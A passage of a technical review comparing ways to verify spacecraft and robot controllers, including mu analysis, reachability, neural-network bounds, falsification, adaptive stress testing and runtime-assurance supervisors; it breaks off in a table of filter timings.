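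*Satellite Dynamics Toolbox Library* (2023) points out that calculating mu exactly is NP-hard, so the computing time can become impossibly long for large problems. Programs calculate an upper and a lower bound instead. If the upper bound is 1.2 and the lower bound is 1.0, every combination within 83 percent of the assumed range is safe, and some combination at the edge of the full range makes the loop unstable. Engineers don't know whether any combination between those two limits also makes it unstable.

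Rodrigues, Preda and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling, robust control synthesis and worst-case analysis for an on-orbit servicing mission*, applied mu analysis to a spacecraft that grips a satellite with its arm, pulls it in and docks it to the spacecraft's body. One attitude controller with fixed settings had to work throughout. They assumed that the satellite's mass was uncertain by 10 percent and the lowest vibration frequency of its solar panels by 20 percent, and allowed for errors in the actuators and the model. Across 330 moments of the mission, mu peaked at 0.79, so the control loop could tolerate 26 percent more uncertainty than they had assumed. The peak came shortly after the arm gripped the satellite, at the lowest vibration frequency of the satellite's panels.

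They then examined the gripping phase, when the connection between arm and satellite gradually stiffens. At an intermediate stiffness, the peak rose to 1.04, so the guarantee covered only 96 percent of the assumed uncertainty. Analyzing only the loose and rigid connections could have missed this shortfall.

Engineers can use the result to decide which moment and which vibration to work on. But Rodrigues and colleagues checked only 330 arm positions, treating each as if the arm had stopped there. The bound covers every allowed mass and frequency at those positions, but conclusions about the positions in between still depend on sampling.

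### How much worse the worst case is

On some spacecraft, the worst case is hardly worse than normal operation. In *Towards New V&V in AOCS/GNC for Industrial Efficiency*, Martin, Winkler and Belien analysed the MetOp-SG weather satellite with twenty uncertain parameters. They ranked the parameters by influence and kept at most six for each mu calculation, because computing time grows with the number of parameters. A local search then adjusted all twenty, starting from the worst combination found.

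For one axis, the pointing error rose from 3.83 to 3.88 arcseconds, while the requirement allowed 61.88. The errors in 1,000 random simulations all stayed below the calculated worst case. Both methods support the same decision here, and the bound's main advantage is that it needs fewer slow simulations. The bound isn't proven for all twenty parameters, because the mu calculation left most of them out and a local search can miss a worse combination. Before that search, some random runs had produced larger errors than the worst combination found with the reduced set of parameters.

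The difference was much larger in *Worst-case Uncertainty Methods in the Precise Pointing Control of Flexible Spacecraft*, by Bezsilla, Patartics and colleagues. They modelled a spacecraft similar to the Earth observation satellite Sentinel-2B, with a flexible solar panel and reaction wheels, which turn the spacecraft by changing their own spin. The fuel mass, the panel's angle and vibration, and the wheels' response were uncertain. They used an optimizer to search for the combination of these values that most amplified disturbances at several chosen frequencies, because standard mu analysis produces large models that are difficult to handle.

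In the combinations it found, disturbances affected roll about 56 times as much (35 decibels more) and pitch 10 times as much (20 decibels more). For most of the plotted responses, these combinations were far worse than the random samples. An engineer who saw only those samples would have greatly underestimated how much the loop amplifies disturbances.

But when Bezsilla and colleagues tested the worst combinations in a detailed nonlinear simulation of the spacecraft tracking two points on the ground, the average roll error rose by only 29 percent, and the controller brought it back to nearly its normal level over time. The effect was probably small because the manoeuvre contained little motion at the frequencies that the loop amplified most. They conclude that frequency-domain checks aren't enough to prove robustness, because pointing requirements limit the error over time. Their method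 also can't rule out an even worse combination, since it constructs bad cases rather than a bound.

### Reachability as a game

Mu analysis shows whether a loop is stable, but a stable robot can still hit a solar panel. Reachability analysis deals with collisions directly. It treats the robot's approach as a game in which one player chooses the thrust to keep the robot safe and the other chooses the disturbance to make it fail. The result is the set of all states from which the second player can force a failure. From any state outside this set, some choice of thrust keeps the robot safe whatever the disturbance.

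In one dimension, this takes a single formula. Suppose a robot is moving towards a panel at speed v and has to stay at least 2 m away. Its thrusters can slow it by a, and a disturbance can push it forwards by b. The first player's best choice is to brake fully, and the second player's is to push fully, so the robot is safe if its distance is at least

2 + v²/(2(a − b))

For a 100 kg robot with 1 N of braking thrust, the deceleration a is 0.01 m/s². At 10 cm/s, it can stop within 50 cm if nothing disturbs it. With a disturbance of 0.2 N against the braking thrust, it needs 62.5 cm. A robot that starts to brake at 2.6 m therefore passes an undisturbed test with 10 cm to spare, but the disturbance can push it 2.5 cm too close.

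With more dimensions, there is usually no such formula. A computer starts with the states that already break the requirement and works backwards in time. At each step, it adds the states from which the second player can force the robot into the set. The computer finds the set's boundary by solving a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, on a grid of states.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance* (Hui, Kam and colleagues, 2026) formulates this game for two satellites in the same circular orbit. The first player controls one satellite. The second controls the other, because its operator's intentions are unknown. The boundary of the dangerous set determines when the first satellite has to start an evasive manoeuvre.

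This game shows what the best possible controller could achieve, but a particular plan may do worse. For example, a plan may keep accelerating the robot when braking would save it. To test a finished plan, engineers have to replace the first player with the plan and let only the disturbance vary.

### Bounds for neural networks

A trained neural network is difficult to analyse by hand because it combines thousands of simple calculations. Evans and Armellin bound its results with Taylor polynomials, which approximate a function with powers of its inputs. They insert the network into the equations of motion, so the starting state determines the whole flight. They then integrate the equations with polynomials instead of single numbers, which gives the final state for every small change δ in the starting state at once.

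Flights from different starting points take different amounts of time, so Evans and Armellin calculate the state at an event, such as the closest approach to the target, rather than at a fixed time. They call the resulting polynomial an event map.

Scaling each change to lie between −1 and 1 makes an event map easy to bound, because every term then lies between minus and plus its coefficient. For example, 0.5 + 0.3δ − 0.1δ² must lie between 0.1 and 0.9. This bound is wider than the true range of 0.1 to 0.7 because it treats δ and δ² as if they could vary independently, but it never leaves out a possible value of the polynomial.

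A Taylor polynomial is accurate only near its centre. Where the estimated error is too large, the program divides the region in half and calculates a new polynomial for each part. With the fourth-order polynomials that Evans and Armellin used, halving a region reduces the error limit by a factor of 32.

The first test used a network that steers a spacecraft to a target about 700 m away, starting anywhere in a rectangle of 110 by 300 m. A flight was acceptable if a combined error score stayed at or below 1, which corresponds to missing by 5 m and 1 cm/s at the closest approach. The program divided the rectangle into 35 parts and found 30 acceptable, covering 92.2 percent of the area. The highest bound on the score was 2.33, and the worst parts were at one edge of the rectangle. Operators could keep the spacecraft out of those parts or retrain the network.

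The score is half the sum of the squared errors, so a spacecraft that misses by 7 m also meets the requirement if its velocity error is zero.

The second test was a flight of about three years from Earth to Mars. Evans and Armellin limited the spacecraft's speed relative to Mars when it reached the edge of the region where Mars's gravity dominates. They set the limit 10 percent above the highest speed in 10,000 randomly chosen optimal flights, so even this limit relied on a Monte Carlo campaign. The program divided the starting region into 478 parts. In two directions, even a tiny change in the starting position moved the spacecraft into a part that exceeded the limit. Evans and Armellin write that one could call this controller inadequate.

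These two tests don't support ESA's description of the method's output as "a validated safety certificate". Evans and Armellin estimate the polynomial's remaining error by fitting a curve to the sizes of its terms and extending it by one order, which is usually reasonable but isn't a proof. They also varied only the starting position. The flights included no pushes, sensor errors or failing thrusters, so the results don't bound the effects of disturbances during flight.

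Other methods can give full proofs for small networks. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes work with Stanford researchers which proved that a network for two-dimensional docking would always eventually dock the spacecraft from anywhere in a bounded region, and never at an unsafe speed. The paper reports that such proofs only work for networks with few inputs and outputs and for fairly simple dynamics.

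*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that the leading programs can't yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems. Some methods become too slow for large networks, and others produce bounds too loose to be useful. The paper's method places simple upper and lower limits around the network and the dynamics, follows both through all the time steps together, and divides the problem where the limits are too loose. It also allows a new disturbance at every step. The paper reports significant improvements over earlier programs.

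### What a bound covers

A bound applies only to the model in the proof, and a real robot can easily depart from that model. In the timed-push example, the controller has to pull the robot back with 0.32 N at 32 cm. If its thrusters can provide only 0.2 N, the equation no longer describes the robot, and the bound is invalid. Martin and colleagues likewise restrict their method to linear problems and exclude modes in which actuators reach their limits. Hui and colleagues state that their guarantee holds for a linear model of motion in one plane, which leaves out sideways motion and the effect of the Earth's flattened shape.

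Engineers choose the set of disturbances, much as they choose the distributions for a random campaign. The rendezvous example in *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) allows an error of 0.2 percent of the maximum thrust. A thruster stuck on at full power when it should be off is an error of 100 percent, which is 500 times as large. A proof for the smaller set wouldn't cover this fault, the only one that made about half of the trials fail in SmallSatSim. Engineers can include such faults in the model, as *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures* (2026) does when it plans motion with reachable sets.

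If the set of allowed disturbances is too large, the analysis will reject every approach, including those that would almost certainly succeed. In the braking example, the required distance grows as the largest allowed disturbance approaches the braking thrust, and once the two are equal, no distance is safe. To choose a useful set, engineers have to decide which disturbances are too unlikely to include, so worst-case analysis still depends on judgments about probability.

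Computing power is the other limit. With 100 grid values for each number in the state, Hui and colleagues' four-number model needs 100 million grid points. A rigid robot moving and turning freely in three dimensions has twelve numbers, so it would need 10²⁴ points. An arm with seven joints adds seven angles and seven speeds, which raises the total to 10⁵² points. A full grid is therefore not feasible for a servicing robot with an arm. Engineers can still prove useful bounds for parts of its task, such as braking in a straight line or holding its attitude after a grip, but they need other evidence that the parts work together.

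## The case for searching for the worst case

A complete simulator of a servicing robot is too complicated for current proof methods, and random runs mostly test harmless disturbances. Some engineers therefore keep the full nonlinear simulator but let an optimizer choose the disturbances. The optimizer uses the results of earlier runs to pick new disturbances that are likely to bring the robot closer to failure.

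A single failed run disproves the claim that no allowed disturbance breaks the plan. Engineers can replay that run, find the cause and repair the plan. In the self-driving truck test, worst-case searches found collisions that the random runs had missed.

### Falsification

Falsification is a search for a disturbance that drives the requirement score below zero. It works as follows:

1. Engineers describe a disturbance as a list of numbers, such as the time, direction and strength of a push or the error in the robot's assumed mass. They set an allowed range for each number.
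2. The simulator runs the plan with one such list, and the scoring rule converts the run into a requirement score.
3. The optimizer uses the scores so far to propose another list.
4. The loop repeats until a score is negative or the computing budget runs out. Engineers can also continue after a failure, to find out how bad the failures get.

The optimizer needs the score because a pass or fail result doesn't indicate which disturbances to try next. If a push at 40 seconds scores 0.6 and the same push at 50 seconds scores 0.1, a later push may well make the plan fail. Without the score, both runs would count as passes. Like a Monte Carlo campaign, the search doesn't need the equations of motion, so it works with any simulator.

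### Differential evolution

Differential evolution is a common optimizer for this job. It starts with a group of random candidates, each a complete list of disturbance values, and simulates all of them. It then challenges every candidate x in turn:

1. It picks three other candidates, a, b and c, at random.
2. It calculates a new list, v = a + F(b − c), where F is a fixed number such as 0.8.
3. It mixes v with x by taking each value at random from one or the other.
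4. It simulates the mixture and replaces x with it if the mixture has a lower requirement score.

Suppose each candidate pairs a centre-of-mass error in millimetres with a thrust error in percent. If a is (6, 1), b is (20, 4) and c is (10, −1), then v is (14, 5). The old candidate x is (12, −3), and the mixture takes its first value from v and its second from x, which gives (14, −3). If x scored 0.20 and the mixture scores 0.05, the mixture replaces x.

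The size of the changes depends on how far apart the candidates are. At first the candidates are spread over the whole range, so the changes are large. As the candidates gather around the most damaging disturbances, the changes shrink and the search becomes finer. Several groups of candidates can also remain in different places for a while, which makes the method less likely to settle on a mild weakness and miss a severe one.

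### A rendezvous in Mars orbit

In an ESA-funded study, *Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Rendezvous Systems in Terminal Phase* (2014), Wang, Menon and colleagues compared this kind of search with random runs. They simulated the last 3,000 m of a 1,575 kg spacecraft's approach to the target it must capture in a Mars sample return mission. The spacecraft makes five hops, holding its position between them, then flies towards the target at decreasing speed and drifts freely until capture.

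At capture, the spacecraft may be at most 20 cm off to the side, with a sideways speed of at most 4 cm/s. Its forward speed has to be within 5 cm/s of the planned 10 cm/s. Wang and colleagues divided each of the three errors by its limit and averaged the results, so a higher score is worse. This average can stay below 100 percent even when the spacecraft fails a requirement. For example, a spacecraft that misses by 40 cm, twice the limit, but has perfect speeds scores only 67 percent. Signal temporal logic, in which a lower score is worse, avoids this problem by giving "A and B" the lower of their two scores.

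The simulator had 118 uncertain parameters. The control system's designers had considered 49 of them, including the spacecraft's mass, its starting position and the alignment of its thrusters. Wang and colleagues added the other 69, such as errors in the gyroscopes and the vibration frequencies of the solar panels. Each run took almost 40 minutes, so they stopped each search after a fixed number of runs.

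Differential evolution started from a bad combination of parameters rather than from random points. Mu analysis of a simplified linear model had found that combination in a couple of minutes. The search was also limited to parameter values for which the linear analysis couldn't guarantee performance. It covered the full ranges of starting positions and thruster misalignments because these didn't fit into the linear model.

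They also tested two other optimizers. Nelder–Mead moves a small cluster of points step by step towards worse results. DIRECT divides the search region into boxes and subdivides the most promising ones. For DIRECT, they fixed the parameters in the linear model at their worst values and searched only the rest.

| Method | Runs | Violations | First violation | Worst average error | Sideways miss in that run |
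|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 1,000 | 7 | Run 65 | 455 times the limit | 270 m |
| Nelder–Mead | 200 | 20 | Run 17 | 396 times the limit | 240 m |
| Differential evolution | 150 | 21 | Run 8 | 1,960 times the limit | 1.2 km |
| DIRECT | 150 | 12 | Run 7 | 1,380 times the limit | 810 m |

Differential evolution found three times as many violations as the random campaign with 15 percent as many runs, and its worst result was 4.3 times as bad. This saved a lot of time, because the 1,000 random runs took 10 to 12 days. The difference in severity matters less, because a spacecraft that misses its target by 270 m has failed as completely as one that misses by 1.2 km. Wang and colleagues trace the failures to a control system that either couldn't begin the final approach or lost control during it.

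The results don't show how much of the improvement came from differential evolution. The search had only 150 runs for 118 parameters, so the starting point from mu analysis probably mattered a great deal, but Wang and colleagues don't report a search without it. Nelder–Mead had the same starting point, yet the worst case it found was slightly milder than the worst random run.

### Why 21 in 150 isn't a failure rate

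The spacecraft failed in 14 percent of the runs using differential evolution, but this doesn't mean that it would fail in 14 percent of its approaches. The optimizer is designed to test conditions close to those that have already caused trouble, so once it finds one failure, it can produce many similar ones. The share also depends on the optimizer. With the same spacecraft and control system, it was 10 percent for Nelder–Mead and 8 percent for DIRECT.

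The random runs do give an estimate of the failure rate, 7 in 1,000 or 0.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 1.4 percent. This estimate applies if the parameters really vary uniformly over their ranges, as assumed in the campaign. Importance sampling can't turn the 14 percent into a failure rate, because differential evolution chooses each new candidate based on the results of earlier runs and doesn't provide the probabilities needed for the correction.

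### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification looks for the disturbance that produces the lowest score, even if it would almost never occur, while adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) explains the reason with a driving example. An oncoming car can always swerve into our lane at the last moment, so a search for any possible collision will find one, but engineers learn more from the most likely collisions.

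The method treats the test as a series of decisions. At each time step, a program called the adversary chooses a disturbance, the simulator advances by one step, and the adversary receives a reward. Over many runs, reinforcement learning adjusts the adversary's choices to increase the total reward, which has three parts:

- **At every step before the end:** the adversary receives log p(x | s), the logarithm of the probability density of the disturbance x in the current state s. Unlikely disturbances therefore cost more.
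- **If the run ends in failure:** it receives a fixed bonus, R.
- **If the run ends without failure:** it loses d, a measure of how far the run was from failure, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the adversary is rewarded for making the whole sequence as likely as possible. Because all failures earn the same bonus, an adversary that has found one can increase its reward only by making the failure more likely, not more severe.

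The adversary can control anything random in the simulation that engineers can give a probability model, but it can't change the control plan itself. For a space robot, this could include sensor noise, small thrust errors, the motion of the client satellite and the moment a camera drops out. It can also include changes to camera images, as in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020).

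Many simulators don't expose their full internal state. Lee and colleagues work around this by letting the adversary choose the random number generator's seed at each step. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the adversary can return to an earlier moment by replaying them, and engineers can reproduce a failure exactly.

To choose the seeds, Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices tried so far. At a point in the tree that the search has visited N times, it picks the seed with the highest value of

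Q + c √(log N / n)

Q is the average reward that followed this seed, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds with few trials, so the search doesn't commit too early to one kind of failure. The search adds new seeds slowly: with the settings in the aircraft tests, it could try about 25 different seeds at a point in the tree over 100 visits. When a run leaves the explored part of the tree, the search completes it with random seeds and updates the averages.

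### The most damaging push and the most likely fatal one

An example shows how the two kinds of search differ. A 100 kg robot coasts past a solar panel 14 cm to its side. It receives three brief sideways pushes, 30, 20 and 10 seconds before it passes the panel. Each push is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 N·s, which is enough to change the robot's sideways speed by 1 mm/s. The test allows pushes of up to four standard deviations.

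An early push has more time to take effect, so if the pushes are x₁, x₂ and x₃ standard deviations, the robot drifts 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ centimetres towards the panel. Its requirement score is 14 cm minus this drift, and touching the panel counts as a failure. The probability density of the pushes is proportional to exp(−(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²)/2).

| Pushes, in standard deviations | Drift | Score | Likelihood relative to (3, 2, 1) |
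|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 14 cm | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 14 cm | 0 | 0.22 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 24 cm | −10 cm | 1 in 24 million |

Falsification would return (4, 4, 4), which has the lowest score. Adaptive stress testing would return (3, 2, 1), the most likely combination that reaches the panel. In that combination, the early push is the strongest because it has the largest effect, but no push is extreme. An engineer who wants the robot to survive every allowed disturbance needs the falsification result, while one with limited time for repairs would usually start with the stress-testing result.

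Adaptive stress testing finds the most likely combination that causes a failure, not the total probability of all such combinations, so neither result is a failure rate. In this example, the probability of touching the panel is slightly below 1 in 10,000, because many other combinations also cause enough drift.

The example also shows why engineers have to set the bonus carefully. The logarithms add up to −7 for (3, 2, 1) and 0 for no pushes, if we leave out a constant that is the same for every sequence. With a bonus of zero, the adversary would earn −7 for causing a failure and −0.14 for doing nothing, since it loses 0.14 for missing the panel by 0.14 m. It would therefore learn to do nothing. A bonus of 100 raises the reward for the failure to 93, so causing it earns more than doing nothing.

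### Results in aviation

Lee and colleagues developed the method to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when the system wasn't giving them instructions.

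The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 runs per encounter. Lee and colleagues found none when they used random runs for the same computing time. Several near collisions occurred because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond. An instruction to climb then sent the aircraft that was now lower towards the one above it. Most failures had more than one cause, such as a crossing at a bad moment combined with a sharp turn.

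With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, the aircraft exchanged conflicting messages in pairs, and all three were told to hold the same climb rate, so they came closer without separating vertically. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it. The result still supports the method, because the search found a real design flaw without any information about how the system worked inside.

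Lee and colleagues then ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the adversary for making only one of them fail. In 2,700 encounters, the search found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and, with the roles reversed, 39 in which only TCAS failed. These counts have the same limitation as the 21 violations in the rendezvous study, so they don't measure how much safer ACAS X is. Estimates of that difference came from large sets of simulated encounters, including one of 75 million in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17 percent.

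RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X in 2018. The stress tests contributed to the case for certification, but *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* describes them as one of several tools that the US Federal Aviation Administration used.

### Combinatorial testing and spacecraft networks

Combinatorial testing also replaces random choice, but it doesn't learn from earlier results. Engineers list a few values for each condition and choose a small set of runs, called a covering array, that includes every combination of any two conditions, or any three or more if they can afford it. Suppose a camera, a thruster and a reaction wheel can each work or fail. Four runs cover every pair:

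| Run | Camera | Thruster | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works | Works | Works |
| 2 | Works | Fails | Fails |
| 3 | Fails | Works | Fails |
| 4 | Fails | Fails | Works |

The saving grows quickly with the number of components. Ten components that can each work or fail have 1,024 combinations, but six runs can cover every pair of component states. According to *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), studies of real software found that combinations of two to four inputs reveal more than 90 percent of failures.

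The remaining failures occur only when more conditions are present at once. For example, the four runs above would miss a plan that fails only when all three components fail. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) adds that engineers have to reduce continuous quantities to a few values. Tests can miss a problem that occurs only between those values.

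The method suits neural networks because it covers a network's inputs instead of its code. Engineers usually check conventional software with tests that exercise every branch and decision in the code. NIST, the US standards institute, explains that this doesn't work for neural networks, because their behaviour depends on connections learned from data rather than on branches.

Behrendt, Mangel and Hobbs have applied both methods to spacecraft. They presented *Combinatorial and Adaptive Stress Testing for Spacecraft Runtime Assured Neural Network Control Systems* on 20 May 2026, according to The Aerospace Corporation's *Aerospace Sessions at 2026 ASCEND*. "Runtime assured" means a supervisor can change the network's commands if they are unsafe.

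Hobbs and colleagues describe when these stress tests took place in the development of a network that later flew on a small satellite. The network chose attitudes that pointed a sensor at its target while keeping it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The team ran the stress tests in a simulator with textbook equations, then moved on to a more detailed model and then to the flight processor. Hobbs and colleagues don't report how many failures the stress tests found.

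A search can find only failures that its simulator can produce. Tests on the flight processor later revealed an error in how the software calculated attitude commands, and showed that the commands came too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres. The earlier stress tests evidently hadn't led the team to correct either problem.

### When the search finds nothing

The main objection to relying on a search is that finding no failures proves little. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found no near collision, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether none was possible or the search missed one. A search that finds no failures also gives no upper limit on the failure rate, as random testing would, because the optimizer's runs aren't a random sample.

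Some failures also occur without any earlier change in the score. Suppose the flight software freezes if two sensor messages arrive within the same millisecond, and the robot then drifts into the panel. Until the messages arrive that close together, their timing has no effect on the robot's distance from the panel. The optimizer has no change in score to guide it, so it is no better than random guessing.

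Engineers can check whether the search is able to find failures by deliberately weakening a copy of the plan, for example by reducing its damping, and seeing whether the optimizer finds the resulting failure within its budget. They can also repeat the search with different starting points and optimizers. If every search finds the planted weakness and none finds a failure in the original plan, that is stronger evidence that the original plan is robust, although it still doesn't establish a bound on the worst case.

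Computing time makes such checks harder. A run in the rendezvous simulator takes 40 minutes, so 2,000 runs, the number Lee and colleagues used for a single encounter, would take one computer 56 days. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend adaptive stress testing when each run takes little computing time. Engineers can search in a fast, simple simulator and replay the failures in a detailed one, but they will miss failures that occur only in the detailed one.

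### False alarms

An optimizer may also produce failures by exploiting errors in the simulator. A gripper moving at 1 m/s covers 1 cm in a 0.01-second time step. If the simulator checks for contact only at the end of each step, the gripper can pass through a bracket 5 mm thick and hit the panel behind it. Random runs at normal speeds might never show this error, but an optimizer that can vary the speed could trigger it repeatedly.

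The aviation tests had a milder version of this problem. In some near collisions, one pilot suddenly flew towards the other aircraft just before they passed. Real pilots receive an early traffic alert that makes this much less likely, but the simulator didn't model its effect. The adversary therefore used behaviour that was even rarer in reality than in the simulator.

Supporters can reply that these errors are easy to catch, because each failure is a run that engineers can replay and inspect. Finding a gripper inside a solid bracket wastes some time but shows them what to fix in the simulator. The same error in a Monte Carlo campaign could change the estimated failure rate without anyone noticing. However, replaying runs only helps engineers catch false alarms, not real failures that the simulator can't reproduce.

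Even in a perfect simulator, a search can produce failures that nobody needs to fix if the allowed ranges are too wide. More than half of the 118 parameters in the rendezvous study were outside the set the designers had considered. Some of the violations may therefore show what happens outside the design's intended conditions. Wang and colleagues included the extra parameters for this purpose, but they don't report which violations depended on them. An engineer would need to know this before deciding to redesign the controller.

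Changing a plan to prevent an unlikely failure can make it worse in normal use. ACAS X could prevent more of the sudden collisions by warning pilots earlier, but would also give more unnecessary warnings. A servicing robot that aborts at the slightest sensor error would be safer in the worst case but might never attach a pod.

Adaptive stress testing reduces this problem by preferring likely failures, but its results then depend on the probability model, as those of a random campaign do. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent. If a thruster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing without a command in any given second, this assumption makes the chance that it fires for a whole minute 1 in 10²⁴⁰, so the adversary would almost never choose it. But a real thruster that sticks open keeps firing, so only the first second is unlikely. Engineers can correct the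 model by recording in the simulator's state that the thruster is stuck, but they have to think of this fault before the search begins.

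## The case for relying on a supervisor during operation

Random runs, bounds and searches all require engineers to choose the possible disturbances in advance, and a robot may meet one that nobody thought of. Some engineers therefore put more trust in runtime assurance, a supervisor that checks commands during operation and changes or replaces those that would break a safety limit. The supervisor doesn't have to identify the cause of a dangerous command. The same distance check can stop a robot from flying into a solar panel whether the cause is a software error, a gap in a neural network's training or an operator's typing mistake.

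Satellites already carry a simple supervisor called "safe mode", which turns the solar panels towards the Sun and tries to contact the ground after a fault. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* calls this a rudimentary form of runtime assurance. The programme of that name (STARS), run by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, developed supervisors that correct dangerous commands while the spacecraft continues its mission.

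A supervisor can be much simpler than the controller it checks. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) tests a neural network that flies a 12 kg spacecraft around a satellite to inspect it. The network has about 70,000 adjustable numbers. Its supervisor enforces six inequalities on distance and speed, which an engineer can check by hand. The inequalities stay the same when engineers retrain the network.

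Supporters can also argue that a supervisor makes a low failure rate easier to demonstrate. Suppose a plan gives a dangerous command in 1 of 1,000 approaches, and the supervisor fails to stop 1 in 100 of those commands. Then 1 approach in 100,000 ends badly. Showing this rate directly at 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. Showing each rate separately at that confidence would take 2,995 such runs of the plan and 299 of the supervisor, provided the supervisor is tested in the same dangerous situations the plan would create.

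### Switching and filtering

A switching supervisor either accepts a command or hands control to a backup controller. At every update, the loop works as follows:

1. The sensors measure the robot's state, and the main controller proposes a command.
2. The supervisor predicts where this command would take the robot.
3. If the robot would stay safe and the backup could still take over afterwards, the supervisor passes the command on unchanged.
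4. Otherwise, it discards the command and runs the backup controller.

The backup may only remove the danger, for example by braking, or it may be a simpler controller that can finish the job.

A filtering supervisor changes the command as little as possible. For each safety limit, engineers define a number h that is positive while the robot is safe, much like a requirement score. The supervisor then looks for the command u closest to the proposed command u_des:

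minimize |u − u_des|² so that dh/dt ≥ −γh for every limit

The condition allows h to fall quickly when it is large but not at all when it reaches zero, so the robot never crosses the limit. The constant γ sets how early the filter reacts. Engineers call h a control barrier function.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that a filter can enforce many limits together, while a switching supervisor usually handles only a few and may step in when it doesn't need to. But a filter needs access to low-level commands such as thrust, which the spacecraft's manufacturer may not provide. Some limits also don't fit the filter's equations, so STARS used switching for the limit on total fuel use.

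### A braking example

Suppose a robot is 10 m from a target, closes at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 0.02 m/s². By the braking formula from the reachability example, it needs 6.25 m to stop. If a disturbance of 0.005 m/s² reduces the net deceleration to 0.015 m/s², it needs 8.33 m. A switching supervisor can therefore let the robot coast until it is 8.33 m from the target and then brake fully.

For a filter, h can be the highest speed from which the robot could still stop, minus its actual speed: h = √(2 × 0.015 × d) − v, where d is the distance to the target. Dunlap and colleagues use a limit of this form, without the allowance for a disturbance. With γ set to 0.1 per second, the two designs treat a robot moving at 0.5 m/s like this:

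| Distance | Switching supervisor | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Accepts the command | Lets the robot speed up by at most 0.013 m/s² |
| 12 m | Accepts the command | Requires braking of at least 0.0075 m/s² |
| 10 m | Accepts the command | Requires braking of at least 0.014 m/s² |
| 8.33 m | Brakes at 0.02 m/s² | Requires braking at 0.02 m/s² |

The filter starts to slow a coasting robot at about 14.7 m, so it intervenes earlier but more gently.

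Suppose the range reading is 2 m too long. At a reading of 10 m, the target is only 8 m away. Even if the supervisor brakes immediately, the disturbance can make the robot hit the target at 10 cm/s. To allow for the error, the supervisor would have to start braking at a reading of 10.33 m.

An error of 2 m is large for a working navigation system. *An Equivariant Filter for Spacecraft Nonlinear Relative Navigation* (2026) reports an average position error of about 0.15 m in simulated approaches that started 500 m from the target. A supervisor designed for errors of about 0.15 m would be safe in normal use but not after a sensor fault.

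The supervisor inherits all these numbers from work done before launch. Braking strength comes from thruster tests and the robot's estimated mass, the range error from sensor tests, and the response time from tests on the flight processor. Engineers have to choose the largest disturbance as they would for a bound. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the required distance can exceed 10 m even with a perfect range reading:

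| Conditions | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| No disturbance | 6.25 m |
| Disturbance of 0.005 m/s² | 8.33 m |
| Same disturbance, and braking starts one second late | 9.00 m |
| Same disturbance, and the robot loses a quarter of its braking thrust | 12.50 m |

A supervisor can also be working as designed but outside the conditions it was built for. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* reports that altitude limits prevented the airliner's collision-avoidance system from giving its higher-level alerts.

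### A supervisor on an air-bearing platform

Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, tested a switching supervisor on ASTROS, a Georgia Tech platform that rotates on a nearly frictionless cushion of air. A person with a joystick tried to point the platform's laser into a ring about 5.5 m away, and the supervisor had to keep the laser out.

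Ten times a second, the supervisor calculated a box containing every state the platform could reach if the joystick command continued for 0.6 seconds. It then calculated boxes containing the states the platform could reach from there over the next 15 seconds under the backup controller. The supervisor allowed the command only if none of the boxes touched the forbidden directions and the last one lay inside a known safe region. Abate and colleagues had already proved that the backup controller would keep the platform inside this region once it was there. The region was small, but the predictions let the platform move outside it whenever a safe return was possible.

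The laser stayed out of the ring, although the operator repeatedly gave commands that would have moved it inside. For each update, the supervisor calculated 156 boxes, one for every 0.1 seconds of prediction. This took about 1 millisecond on average, well within the 100-millisecond update interval.

The guarantee assumes that disturbance torques stay within 0.02 N·m on each axis. In the earlier thruster example, one failed thruster produced 0.5 N·m, 25 times that limit. Twelve motion-capture cameras, which a servicing robot wouldn't have in orbit, also contributed to the platform's position and attitude estimates. Abate and colleagues locked the platform's sideways motion, so the experiment didn't test collision avoidance between moving bodies.

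### Timing on space processors

A supervisor must finish its calculation before the next command is due, and processors for space are often much slower than those on the ground. As part of STARS, Dunlap and colleagues tested three kinds of filter on a radiation-tolerant board. An explicit filter uses safety formulas that engineers write in advance. An implicit filter predicts the backup controller's path during operation. A discrete filter calculates the state at the next time step, which usually requires a slower solver.

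| Filter | Typical time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
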